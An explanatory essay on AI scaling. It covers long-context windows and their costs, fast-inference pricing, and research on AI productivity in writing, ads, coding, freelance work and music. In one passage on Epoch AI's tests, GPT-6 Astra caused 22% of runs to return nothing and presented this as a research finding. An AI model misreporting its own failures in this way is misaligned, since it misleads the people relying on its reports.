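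Subquadratic, a startup, has reduced the computation the most. Its method, SSA, chooses tokens by their content, and the computation for choosing them grows only in proportion to the input's length. The company's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) reports that an attention layer using SSA needs 23 times less computation than a dense one at 128,000 tokens, and 575 times less at four million. Savant produces its first token after about 10 seconds for an input of one million tokens and 45 seconds for four million, so the wait grows almost in proportion to the length.

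These savings have a price. Merged entries lose detail, and a selector can pass over the one sentence that matters.

Customers have seen some of the benefit. In March 2026 Willison noted that Anthropic charged its standard price per token across the million-token window of Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Google still charged more for Gemini 3.1 Pro inputs above 200,000 tokens, as did OpenAI for GPT-5.4 inputs above 272,000. Even at a flat price, a million-token question costs 25 times as much as a 40,000-token one. Developers can reduce the cost of further questions about the same documents by keeping the cache, which DeepSeek stores on disk.

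### How large windows are now

Epoch AI measured thirtyfold yearly growth in the longest context windows from mid-2023 to mid-2025. Google's PaLM 2 accepted 8,000 tokens in May 2023, its Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted two million a year later, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout accepted ten million in April 2025. If growth had continued at that pace, the longest context window would now be about three billion tokens.

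That growth has not continued. Protea and Fern have the same ten-million-token window that Scout had more than a year earlier. In May 2026 Subquadratic announced a window of 12 million and aimed for 100 million by the end of the year, according to eWeek's *Subquadratic Launches SubQ, a 12M-Token AI Model for Long-Context Tasks*. The company released Savant in December with a window of four million. Instead, windows of a million tokens have become common among leading models, including Anthropic's Claude models, DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3.

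The largest context windows were also poor guides to how much text a model could use. Epoch AI estimated the longest input at which each model still scored 80% accuracy on two tests. Llama 4 Scout, which has a ten-million-token window, reached only 464 tokens. The June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which has a one-million-token window, reached about 877,000. The estimates are noisy, since a May version reached only 26,000. But the best result rose more than 250-fold in nine months, much faster than window sizes grew.

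### How much of the window models can use

A model's effective context is the longest input on which it still does a given task well. In July 2025 Chroma, which makes search software for AI applications, published *Context Rot*, a study that gave 18 models simple tasks with increasingly long inputs. The models became less reliable as the input grew, even when they only had to copy out a list of repeated words.

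Newer models still have this problem, though some much less than others. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on inputs from 8,000 to a million tokens. On average, a model's mean score over lengths up to a million tokens was 24% lower than its mean score over lengths up to 128,000. The drop was 8.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 60.5% for GLM-4.7, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, when it ran without reasoning.

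Some of this loss arose because Huang and colleagues cut out the middle of any input that was too long for a model's window, so the model may never have received the answer. That can't explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro, which takes a million tokens, fell from 85 to 50 on finding particular items, yet it scored 98 on learning from examples in its context. For many models, understanding of code also held up better than searching and answering questions.

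These results are more encouraging for loading a codebase than for finding one fact in an archive. They are also mildly encouraging for learning on the job, although the test requires sorting short texts into categories from labelled examples, which is much easier than learning an accountant's work.

Model performance drops on harder tasks well before the context window is full. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) kept most inputs at 128,000 tokens and made the tasks harder. Several leading models scored well at first, but their scores collapsed as the difficulty rose. *LEAPS* (2026) tested 30 models on inputs of up to 512,000 tokens. Some models were equally good at recalling facts but differed in how well they tracked a changing situation or learned a pattern. Performance on both tracking and learning fell as inputs grew.

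Savant scored 92.6% at four million tokens on RULER, a set of 13 tasks that mostly involve finding and combining items. That is impressive at a length few models accept, but it doesn't show how well Savant reasons about what it finds. Mirendil used RULER for a basic check of Fern but had not published its full long-context results when Yang reported on the model in October.

Part of the difficulty may come from what the extra text contains. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) added either neutral text or statements that contradicted the right answer. With neutral text, a 1.5-billion-parameter model lost no accuracy at up to 32,000 tokens. A single contradictory statement multiplied the loss by 9 to 110, depending on the model. Across 126,473 trials on five models, the share of attention on the right evidence explained 35% to 58% of the variation in the loss, while input length explained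 2% to 8%.

A contract with amendments contains many passages that compete in this way. For example, clause 14 may give thirty days while an amendment gives sixty. An archive that also includes old drafts would contain even more. The experiments stopped at 32,000 tokens, so they can't show that length remains harmless at a million. An earlier experiment by Du and colleagues found that length alone reduced performance somewhat, even when the model couldn't attend to the added text.

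The position of the evidence in the input also affects performance. In *General Decision Models* (2026), all three models did worst when the supporting sentence was near the middle. They included DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which accepts a million tokens, even though no input in this test was longer than 16,000.

Keeping its full history can also make an agent perform worse. Epoch AI points to Vending Bench, a test in which models run a simulated vending-machine business. Some strayed from the task and lost large sums long before their context windows were full. Similarly, chatbot users sometimes start a new conversation because the model keeps returning to its earlier mistakes.

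### What long training does to a model

A model needs training on long text to use a long window well, but this training may weaken its performance on tasks that don't involve long text. When Uzunoglu and colleagues trained small models on books, scores on questions given without supporting text peaked at a training window of about 2,048 tokens. Prediction of ordinary text was best at about 8,192 tokens and got worse with longer windows. The pattern held for all four model sizes (20, 55, 259 and 750 million parameters), though even the largest is far smaller than any leading model.

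In a further run, Uzunoglu and colleagues kept the sequences the same length but removed the connections between distant parts of the text. Both the improvement and the later decline disappeared, so the useful information in distant text, rather than length alone, seems to have caused them.

This fits their explanation that a model stores less in its weights when it can find the information nearby. They tested this by further training only certain weights in some models. Training only the feed-forward layers, where models appear to store much of their knowledge, improved results when the models had no supporting documents. Training only the attention weights improved results when the models had helpful documents, but made them more easily misled by wrong ones.

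The effect depends on the task. In another experiment, training very small models with more examples in the context made them rely on those examples for simple logical and text operations, but made no difference for arithmetic on the last digit of a number.

The book experiments tested models on short inputs with no added documents. They measured how much long-context training hurts performance on such inputs, but not most of what a model might gain from that training when given a long input.

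Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early*, measured those gains. They trained models on passages of 4,000 tokens, then continued with passages of 32,000. From 109 combinations of model size and training data, they derived a scaling law:

log(LongPPL) = A/N^α + B_s/D_s^β_s + B_l/D_l^β_l + C

- The left side is the model's average loss on tokens that are much easier to predict with the help of distant text.
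- N is the number of parameters, leaving out those that convert tokens into numbers.
- D_s is the number of tokens in the short-passage training, and D_l is the number in the long-passage training.
- The other letters are constants that Qiao and colleagues fitted to their results.

The law predicted the results of larger models from those of smaller ones with an average error below 2%. Qiao and colleagues then trained a model with 1.22 billion parameters on about 100 billion tokens of long passages, more than eight times the largest amount used to fit the law. The model followed the predicted curve, and its RULER scores showed no clear sign of levelling off. The gains remained after the researchers extended the window to 128,000 tokens, and also appeared on tasks for agents that search the web and use tools. The law can't hold forever, because C is negative and the loss can't fall below zero.

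These results are compatible with those of Uzunoglu and colleagues, who kept the total amount of training fixed and tested short inputs. Qiao and colleagues added long-context training to short-context training and tested the models mainly on long inputs and agent tasks. Large developers are closer to Qiao's approach, and some already use around a trillion tokens for long-context training. They have good reason to expect better performance on long inputs, but they would have to check separately whether the model still knows as much when it isn't given a long input.

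### Alternatives to a larger window

Retrieval is the most established way to handle long material without a larger context window. Software divides the documents into passages, searches for those most relevant to the question, and puts only those in the model's context. To find a single fact in a ten-million-token archive, the model might read only 10,000 tokens. If contradictory passages harm answers more than length does, leaving them out could also improve the answer.

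Retrieval fails when the search misses relevant text. A search for the notice period would find clause 14, but it could miss an amendment that doubles every deadline in the contract without mentioning notice.

Summarising earlier context lets an agent continue for as long as its user likes. But the software has to write the summary before anyone knows which details will matter later. Subquadratic makes this objection to both retrieval and summaries, and it is a good one, although the company has a commercial interest in longer context windows.

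Models can also search their own input. Coding agents already do this when they look up a function's name and open only the files that use it. In *Recursive Language Models* (2025), Alex Zhang, Tim Kraska and Omar Khattab stored the input outside the context window and let the model write code to examine it and call copies of itself to read selected parts. On a difficult test with inputs of about 132,000 tokens, GPT-5-mini gave more than twice as many correct answers this way as the larger GPT-5 did by reading the input directly. Subquadratic objects that searching in many rounds is slow and expensive and can still miss something.

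Subquadratic's own results suggest that much valuable work doesn't need a context window of several million tokens. Savant scored 66.4% on a test of programming by agents, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 71.0%. Savant was only 0.3 points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna on a test of reasoning across several documents.

The case for larger windows is stronger for learning on the job, because it is hard to know in advance what to retrieve or summarize, but there is much less evidence for this use. At Epoch AI's recording rate, even Fern's window would be full before the end of its first working day.

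## Why faster inference is worth paying for

In February 2026 Anthropic began selling Claude Opus 4.6 at two speeds. The model normally cost $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. Fast mode wrote up to 2.5 times as fast, with no improvement in the answers, and cost $30 and $150. Willison points out in *16 posts tagged “llm-performance”* that this was six times the normal price. The case for rapid scaling assumes that many customers will pay for speed, because a faster model gets more done with the same training data and context window.

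### What "faster" can mean

The model can process all the input tokens together, so the time to the first token depends mostly on how fast the hardware can compute and how many other requests are in the queue.

The number of tokens per second one user receives is harder to raise because each token depends on the ones before it, so the model has to write them one at a time.

Throughput is the total number of tokens a chip produces per second across all its users. Individual users don't notice it, but it largely determines the developer's cost per token.

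A model can write quickly but take a long time to start answering, or the reverse. *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, from the independent tester Artificial Analysis, lists an output speed of 103 tokens per second for that model at its highest reasoning setting, but a wait of 232 seconds for the first token of the answer. Most of that wait is presumably hidden reasoning, since the model could write about 24,000 tokens in that time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra writes at most 54 tokens per second, but at its lowest reasoning setting it starts answering within 2.5 seconds, according to Artificial Analysis.

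Anthropic's *Fast mode* promises more output tokens per second, but not an earlier first token. Users can still see an answer sooner when the model reasons first, because hidden reasoning is also output.

### Why one user's speed costs so much

To generate a token, the hardware has to read all the model's active weights from memory, which usually takes much longer than the arithmetic. The top speed for one user is therefore roughly the number of bytes the hardware can read per second (its memory bandwidth) divided by the number it has to read for each token.

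The 70-billion-parameter model from the calculation of long-context costs takes up 140 GB when stored at two bytes per parameter. A server with eight Nvidia H100s can read about 26.8 TB per second from memory. It has to read all the weights to generate each token, which takes 5.2 milliseconds, so it can't generate more than 191 tokens per second for one user. The arithmetic for each token takes less than a twentieth of a millisecond, and the arithmetic units, the expensive part of the chip, sit idle for the rest of the time.

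Developers put that idle capacity to work by batching, which means serving many users together. The server reads the weights once and uses them to compute the next token for everyone in the batch. It still has to read each user's KV cache separately, and that slows everyone down. If every user has 10,000 tokens of context, each cache adds 3.3 GB. At $2 per chip-hour, the trade-off looks like this:

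| Users in the batch | Data read per step | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total | Hardware cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 143 GB | 187 | 187 | $24 |
| 10 | 173 GB | 155 | 1,550 | $2.90 |
| 100 | 468 GB | 57 | 5,730 | $0.78 |

These speeds are upper limits, because real servers also lose time when chips exchange results. Cutting the batch from 100 users to 10 makes the output 2.7 times as fast and 3.7 times as expensive. Cutting it from 10 to 1 adds only another 20% to the speed and multiplies the cost by eight. A developer could sell a 2.5-fold speedup this way, but not a 14-fold one.

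Mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro make small batches more attractive, because a server with one user reads only the parameters active for that user's token. In a large batch, different users' tokens use different groups of parameters, so the server reads most of the model at every step.

### How developers speed up the output

In *Two different tricks for fast LLM inference*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke guessed that Anthropic's fast mode used smaller batches. He compared it to paying for a bus's empty seats so that it leaves as soon as you board. A reader objected that waiting for a batch to fill delays only the first token, and Goedecke agreed that lighter buses driving faster would be a better comparison. Anthropic says only that fast mode runs the same model in a faster configuration.

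Another reader suggested that Anthropic might be making more use of speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text and the large model checks it. Yaniv Leviathan, Matan Kalman and Yossi Matias described the method in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (2022):

1. The small model quickly drafts a few tokens, such as "within sixty days of".
2. The large model processes the whole draft together, reading its weights only once, and works out the probability p that it would have given each token. The small model gave the same token a probability of q.
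3. The software goes through the draft from the start. It keeps a token if p is at least as high as q, and otherwise keeps it with probability p/q.
4. At the first rejected token, the software discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement from a distribution that corrects for the small model's errors. If it keeps the whole draft, the large model supplies one extra token.

The rule in the third and fourth steps ensures that every possible output is exactly as likely as if the large model had written it alone. If the software keeps each drafted token with probability a, and the draft has k tokens, one pass of the large model yields on average:

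(1 − a^(k+1)) / (1 − a)

With an 80% chance of keeping each token, a four-token draft yields an average of 3.4 tokens per pass. A ten-token draft yields only 4.6, because when one token is rejected, all the tokens after it are discarded too. Leviathan and colleagues used this method to make a translation and summarisation model two to three times faster. Checking the discarded tokens takes extra arithmetic, which adds little delay in a small batch but takes computing capacity from other users' requests in a large one.

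Larger speedups need different hardware. Cerebras, which makes chips and sells fast inference on them, turns a whole silicon wafer into one chip of about 70 square inches, while an H100 is slightly over one square inch. Cerebras' *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (2026) explains that each wafer has 44 GB of on-chip memory, which the processor can read far faster than the separate memory beside an ordinary AI chip. The model's weights stay in this on-chip memory. A model too big for one wafer is split by layer across several, and every token passes from one wafer to the next. The 70-billion-parameter model would need at least four wafers.

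OpenAI's first model on these chips, GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, appeared in February 2026 and wrote more than 1,000 tokens per second. But it was a smaller version of GPT-5.3-Codex, and Goedecke found that it made tool-use mistakes that the full model would not have made. Six months later, OpenAI put a full leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same kind of chip. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced speeds of up to 750 tokens per second, up to 14 times the model's standard speed.

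Developers can make inference faster still by giving up flexibility. The startup Taalas built Meta's Llama 3.1 8B directly into a chip and reached 17,000 tokens per second, according to Willison. But the model dates from 2024 and has only eight billion parameters, and replacing it means making new chips.

### What customers pay

Anthropic has since dropped its sixfold premium for fast mode. For Opus 4.8, fast mode cost $10 and $50 per million tokens, twice the standard price (*Claude Opus 4.8 Fast Mode*). Fast mode also costs twice the standard price for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. In *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, Franzen (2026) reported that these models are up to 30% faster than their predecessors at standard speed and 20% cheaper.

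OpenAI charges the same premium. Its *Fast mode for API Customers*, from July 2026, offers GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 2.5 times the speed for $10 and $60. The standard price was $5 and $30, according to Appwrite's *What is GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast*. Customers may get less than the maximum speed. If 750 tokens per second is 14 times the standard speed, the standard speed is about 54 and 2.5 times that is 135, but OpenAI guaranteed its enterprise customers only 80.

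For GPT-6.2 Astra, its newest top model, OpenAI sells almost every degree of patience. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists these prices:

| Service | Price per million output tokens | Compared with standard |
|---|---|---|
| Batch, for work that can wait | $20 | 0.5 |
| Background, within eight hours | $24 | 0.6 |
| Background, within two hours | $28 | 0.7 |
| Standard | $40 | 1 |
| Fast | $80 | 2 |
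| Ultrafast, until 28 February 2027 | $120 | 3 |
| Ultrafast, from 1 March 2027 | $240 | 6 |

From March, customers who choose the fastest service will pay twelve times as much as those who choose the slowest for the same tokens from the same model.

Cerebras' *Why the AI Race Shifted to Speed* (March 2026) treated the original price of Anthropic's fast mode as evidence that speed may be worth more than intelligence. Anthropic charged 66% more for Opus than for its weaker Sonnet model, but six times the standard Opus price for the faster version. However, a list price shows what a seller hopes to get, and Anthropic soon cut the fast mode price by two thirds.

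Demand for Ultrafast is better evidence. Sina Finance's *Cerebras首席执行官：公司难以满足OpenAI Ultrafast容量要求* (2026), a newsflash citing Cerebras's chief executive, reports that by November demand was so far above capacity that customers faced usage limits. That demand is still hard to interpret, because capacity may be small and OpenAI is charging half the eventual price for its newest models. How much customers value the speed will be clearer once they have to pay six times the standard rate.

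### Where speed stops paying

Suppose an agent fixing a bug writes 100,000 tokens, one after another, and spends ten minutes running tests. The table uses GPT-5.6 Sol's speeds and GPT-6.2 Astra's prices, assuming that the newer model's tiers run at similar speeds.

| Output speed | Writing | Whole job | Speedup of the job | Price of the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 tokens per second | 31 minutes | 41 minutes | – | $4 |
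| 135 tokens per second | 12 minutes | 22 minutes | 1.8 times | $8 |
| 750 tokens per second | 2 minutes | 12 minutes | 3.3 times | $12, or $24 from March |
| Unlimited | 0 minutes | 10 minutes | 4.1 times | – |

A 14-fold faster model makes the job only 3.3 times faster, because the tests still take ten minutes. Even an infinitely fast model couldn't finish sooner than that. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The overall speedup depends heavily on how long the part that doesn't speed up takes. If the tests took one minute, the job would be almost ten times faster, but if they took an hour, it would be only one and a half times faster.

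Moving from standard to Fast saves 18.5 minutes for $4, or about $13 per hour saved. Moving from Fast to Ultrafast saves another ten minutes, at $24 per hour saved now and $95 from March. These figures exclude the cost of input. An agent's software sends the growing history back to the model at every step, and in Artificial Analysis's tests Fable 5.2 read about 100 tokens for each one it wrote. OpenAI charges a hundredth of the output price for cached input, so at that ratio input would roughly double the bill and the cost of each hour saved. A company whose programmers cost it $100 an hour should therefore pay for Fast, and probably for Ultrafast at the current price, but not at the March price.

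This also assumes that the programmer waits for the result. Someone who starts five agents and goes to a meeting gains much less. OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ* advises customers not to use Fast mode for large background jobs, because such jobs often don't need it.

Cerebras tested whole tasks as well as output speed. On GDPval, a test of professional work such as legal briefs and engineering reports, GPT-5.6 Sol finished 5.6 times faster with Ultrafast. If the output really was 14 times faster, about 12% of the original time must have been spent on things other than writing. This result is better than the one in the example, but Cerebras sells the chips, and office documents don't need long test runs.

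Some saved minutes are also worth more than others. An OpenAI researcher, Jeffrey Wang, told Cerebras that tasks that used to take a couple of minutes now finish before there is time to switch to something else. Saving those two minutes may be worth more than saving ten minutes of an hour-long job, because the researcher stays focused on the task. OpenAI also suggests using Ultrafast to diagnose a failing system during an outage, spot fraud during a transaction, and answer a customer on the phone. In these cases, even a good answer may be worth very little if it arrives late.

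Goedecke doubts that speed matters much to most people who use agents, because they spend more time dealing with mistakes than waiting. He would not accept 20% more mistakes for six times the speed. This is a good argument against Spark, but not against a fast mode that runs the same model.

Speed can reduce mistakes, because the model can reason for longer within the same wait. In three minutes, it can write about 9,700 tokens at 54 tokens per second, or 135,000 at 750. In the OpenAI charts that Ord discussed, the large gain in mathematics took 100 times as much reasoning. Someone used to one-minute answers would wait an hour and forty minutes for that gain at the old speed, but only about seven minutes if the model wrote 14 times faster. They would still pay for all the extra tokens, and at a higher rate.

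### Whether speed decides who builds the next model

AI developers may value speed more than any of their outside customers do. OpenAI says its researchers often start a batch of experiments in the evening and read the results the next morning. It envisions them completing several rounds in one working day with Ultrafast.

Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who worked on its reasoning models, said on the *Latent Space* podcast in June 2025 that long reasoning times slow down research. When models answered at once, researchers could test an idea immediately. If a model has to reason for hours or weeks, every experiment that tests it takes at least that long. Running more experiments in parallel helps only partly, because researchers need the results of one to design the next. Brown considered this the strongest argument for expecting slower progress.

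Cerebras argues that because developers now use their own models to build the next ones, the developer with the fastest inference will, other things being equal, finish its next model first. As evidence, it notes that Anthropic's teams were using the faster Opus 4.6 before customers could buy it. It also cites a finding by the payments company Stripe that twice as many startups reached $10 million in annual revenue within three months of launch in 2025 as in 2024. The Stripe finding is weak support for faster inference, since Anthropic and OpenAI didn't launch the fast services Cerebras describes until 2026. Coding agents may well have helped those startups, but they could have done so at ordinary speed.

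The case for paying for faster inference is strongest when inference takes up most of the time. This is true of an experiment that tests whether new instructions improve a model's answers to 2,000 questions. Reinforcement learning also involves a lot of inference, since the model has to write out every attempt. Developers can run many attempts in parallel, so throughput matters more for short tasks, but extra hardware shortens a single long attempt only if it makes the output faster.

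In much research, though, most of the time goes to steps that faster inference doesn't shorten. Suppose an agent takes half an hour to write the code for an experiment, the experiment trains a small model for six hours, and a researcher spends an hour studying the result. Making the agent 14 times faster shortens the cycle from seven and a half hours to just over seven. In biology, the delay may be a cell culture that takes a week to grow. OpenAI doesn't give the timings needed to tell whether its overnight experiments are limited in this way. Its engineers are also still responsible for judging and deploying the fixes that Ultrafast helps them prepare, so the pace depends on how fast they can read.

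A developer gains a lead only if it is faster than its competitors. If every laboratory gets similar chips, they may all build their next models sooner without changing who is first. Even a developer that expects no lead from fast hardware has reason to buy it, because it could fall behind without it.

### Cheaper tokens and larger bills

Customers pay extra for speed even as tokens get cheaper. In March 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the price of reaching a given level of performance was falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. But customers move to better models, and the price of OpenAI's best widely available model has fallen by only a third, from $60 per million output tokens for GPT-4 at its launch in March 2023 to $40 for GPT-6.2 Astra now.

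If the price per token falls to a tenth and people use thirty times as many tokens, total spending triples. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who noticed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal.

Google reported that its products and services processed 9.7 trillion tokens a month in April 2024, 480 trillion a year later and more than 1.3 quadrillion by October 2025, a rise of more than 130-fold in a year and a half. In February 2026 it said that outside developers alone were using over 10 billion tokens a minute, up from 7 billion a quarter earlier.

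Google's revenue from those tokens may not have grown nearly as much. The monthly totals include tokens from features that users don't pay for directly, such as automatic summaries in search results. A large share of the tokens agents use may also be history that the model rereads at each step, which is billed at a small fraction of the usual price.

In Artificial Analysis's tests, a task cost $0.82 with GPT-6 Astra at its lowest reasoning setting and $26.54 with Fable 5.2 at its highest, although Fable 5.2 is cheaper per token. Agents and long reasoning let customers spend about thirty times as much on the same question, and some will if the better answer is worth it.

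Faster output adds to this because people can order more work in a day. In the example, a programmer who waits for each job to finish could complete 11 in eight hours at standard speed and 39 with Ultrafast. If the programmer also had time to review 39 fixes, the daily bill for output would rise from $44 to $468, or to $936 from March.

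## Expected gains in content generation

The fourth step in the case for rapid scaling is that the gains in content and science are large. Content here includes text, software, images, video, music and advertising. Companies already pay people to make all of these, so researchers can compare AI with those workers on speed and quality.

### What each input should improve

More training data should widen a model's range and improve its style. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) paid 28 writers, nearly all from leading American creative-writing programmes, $75 for each passage they wrote in the style of a particular author. AI models did the same task and reached an expert level after further training on high-quality books. This favours choosing data well over collecting more of it, since even a large collection of good novels is tiny compared with the trillions of tokens models are trained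 on.

Longer context should keep a long work consistent. If chapter 3 is still in the context window, the model can check that a character's eyes are the same colour in chapter 30. A million-token window easily holds a novel, but a two-hour film sampled twice a second takes 3.6 million tokens, at Epoch AI's figure of 250 tokens per image. All 24 frames a second would take 43 million, several times the largest windows on offer. Software could use far fewer tokens by storing descriptions of the characters and sets instead.

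Faster inference helps most with live editing. A 1,000-word article is about 1,300 tokens, which a model takes 25 seconds to write at 54 tokens per second and less than two seconds at 750. At the higher speed, an editor can try ten openings in the time it takes to discuss one. For bulk work, such as product descriptions for a whole catalogue, price matters more than speed. At GPT-6.2 Astra's standard rate, the article costs about five cents, not counting any hidden reasoning.

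### What companies expect

In April 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generates 75% of the company's new code, which engineers then approve. The figure was just over a quarter in late 2024. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, collects several such statements. The payments company Stripe accepts more than 1,300 code changes a week that contain no human-written code. Shopify, which runs online shops, requires teams to show why AI can't do a job before asking to hire someone.

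The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that Meta wanted to fully automate ad creation by the end of 2026. A business would supply a picture of its product and a budget, and Meta's software would produce the text, images and video and choose who sees them. Netflix told investors in July 2025 that AI had helped it finish a scene of a collapsing building ten times faster than it could have with conventional visual effects.

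OpenAI promotes time savings on office work. Its *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on a test of computer tasks at about 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes.

Most of these numbers measure how much companies use AI or how well it performs on a seller's own test. Google's 75% figure doesn't measure whether its engineers finish sooner or its products work better.

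### Writing and analysis

In the best-known early experiment, published in 2023, Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 453 college-educated professionals short writing tasks typical of their occupations and let half of them use ChatGPT. That group took 40% less time, and evaluators rated its work 18% higher. According to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), most participants with ChatGPT submitted its text with little or no change. The experiment therefore largely compared ChatGPT's writing with people's.

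Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, measured how these gains grow as models improve, which matters more to the case for scaling. Merali randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to work alone or with one of 13 models on tasks such as interpreting a statistical test or evaluating a supplier's contract. With AI, the average grade rose from 3.32 to 3.91 out of 7, and faster work raised base pay per minute by 81%. Including bonuses, pay per minute rose by 146%. The larger figure is due largely to a bonus that doubled the pay for any task graded 5 or higher, even if the improvement that earned it was modest.

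Using a better model helped much less than using a model at all. Each year of progress cut the time per task by 8%, or about two minutes of a 25-minute task. Ten times as much training computation cut it by 6.3%, so a hundred times as much would cut it by about 12%.

Quality rose with computation when the models worked alone, but not when people worked with them. Merali suggests that people stop once the result is good enough. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, came to a similar view of Anthropic's newest model without running an experiment. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), he thinks the model is no better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes, and recommends it for difficult, complex or long tasks.

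Merali found no clear gain on tasks that required several steps with other software, such as making a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it. But the participants had only a text chatbot with few tools, so this result doesn't apply to current agents.

### Advertising

Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, randomly paired 2,234 people with another person or with an AI agent. The teams made 11,024 ads for a think tank's annual report. People who worked with the agent produced 50% more ads per person, with better text but worse images. Ju and Aral then ran the ads on the social network X, where users saw them about five million times. Overall, the two groups' ads performed about equally well. The agent used DALL-E 3, an image model from 2023, so a newer one might do better.

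*LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) also found near parity when it showed people ads side by side. The AI-written ones received 51.14% of the clicks.

AI-written content can outperform human-written content if a company makes many versions and tests them. In *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (2026), a model rewrote ads that people had written, and researchers tested 50 versions on a real audience. The top six were all AI-refined, and the best got 45.1% more engagement than the best human-written ad, though the top result among 50 is usually partly due to luck.

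The researchers could not have picked that winner in advance, because the version their prediction model ranked first came 43rd. The model still helped narrow the choices, since its top 30 included five of the six versions that beat the best human ad. Making more versions is therefore worthwhile when a company has enough viewers to test them on.

### Programming

Early experiments on programming found large gains. In a 2023 trial, programmers using GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, finished a set task 56% faster, according to *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026). Field trials with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company found a gain of 26%. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) notes that junior developers accounted for most of this gain and that senior developers who knew their code well gained little or nothing.

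*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) found that experienced developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when allowed to use AI. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, asked 16 developers to do 246 tasks on software they knew well, and decided at random whether AI was allowed for each task. Afterwards, the developers believed AI had made them 20% faster, which makes surveys in which programmers estimate their own gains hard to trust.

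The experiment used models from early 2025, which are now badly out of date. METR tried again with newer tools, but by February 2026 some developers were withholding tasks from the study that they didn't want to do without AI. Those were probably the tasks on which AI helped most, and METR called its new figures "very weak evidence".

Data from the software that companies use to manage their code covers far more people. By May 2026 the analytics company Faros AI was tracking 22,000 developers. *Vibe Coding* reports that individual developers continued to produce more, but code review time, bugs and failures grew several times faster than output. Without a control group, it's hard to say how much of this AI caused.

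Faster writing could lead to slower work. Suppose a programmer needs an hour to write a function and an agent needs one minute. If the programmer then spends 20 minutes checking the agent's version and 15 minutes fixing it, using the agent saves 24 minutes. If the code is unfamiliar and checking takes 50 minutes instead, the job takes six minutes longer than it would have without the agent. An agent that wrote the function 14 times faster would save less than another minute in either case, whereas making the code easier to check could save much more.

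### Whole jobs

Epoch AI tested six models on work its own staff do, such as designing charts and planning research projects. It graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that no model met this standard on any task, not even the two that lead Epoch AI's index of model capabilities.

In an earlier round of the same tests, published in October, the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) counts anything below 100% as a failed task, because a person still has to find and fix the mistakes. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of the answers so tightly that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then presented this as a finding about the models it was testing. Fable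 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's style but still designed a graph that was too crowded to read easily. It is not clear that better training data or longer context would have prevented either mistake, since both were failures of judgement.

Models already do some simpler work well enough. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from the tests because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and Epoch AI now partly automates that work. They expect models to reach 100% on more tasks as they improve.

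The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI can complete a paid freelance project to a standard the client would accept. It covers 240 projects in fields such as design, animation, audio and architecture, worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent's success rate rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in about eight months. A small improvement in quality can raise this rate sharply if many projects were just short of acceptable.

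AI does better when it isn't given fixed requirements. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) asked Fable 5.2 to make the most impressive thing it could. In one attempt, the model produced a video that Mollick considers about as good as a human expert's. But it could choose a subject that suited it, which a freelancer working for a client usually can't.

### Music and the limits of attention

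Music shows what can happen when content becomes almost free to make. The French streaming service Deezer, which uses software to detect songs made entirely by AI, received about 10,000 of them a day in early 2025 and 75,000 a day in April 2026, according to The Star's *AI-generated music now makes up 44% of new songs on Deezer* (2026). Deezer's announcement *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) put the daily figure at nearly 90,000 in October, which is about six months of music at three minutes a song. On peak days, these songs made up more than half of all uploads.

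Yet these songs make up only 1–3% of streams on Deezer, and up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. Fraudsters upload songs, have bots play them and collect the royalties. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a musician with making more than $10 million this way. If the 2025 fraud rate still holds, people playing AI songs account for as little as 0.15–0.45% of Deezer's streams.

Poor quality doesn't seem to be the reason. In a Deezer-commissioned survey of 9,000 people, 97% couldn't tell two AI songs from one human song. Random guessing should have produced more than 3% correct answers, so people may share a wrong idea of what AI music sounds like.

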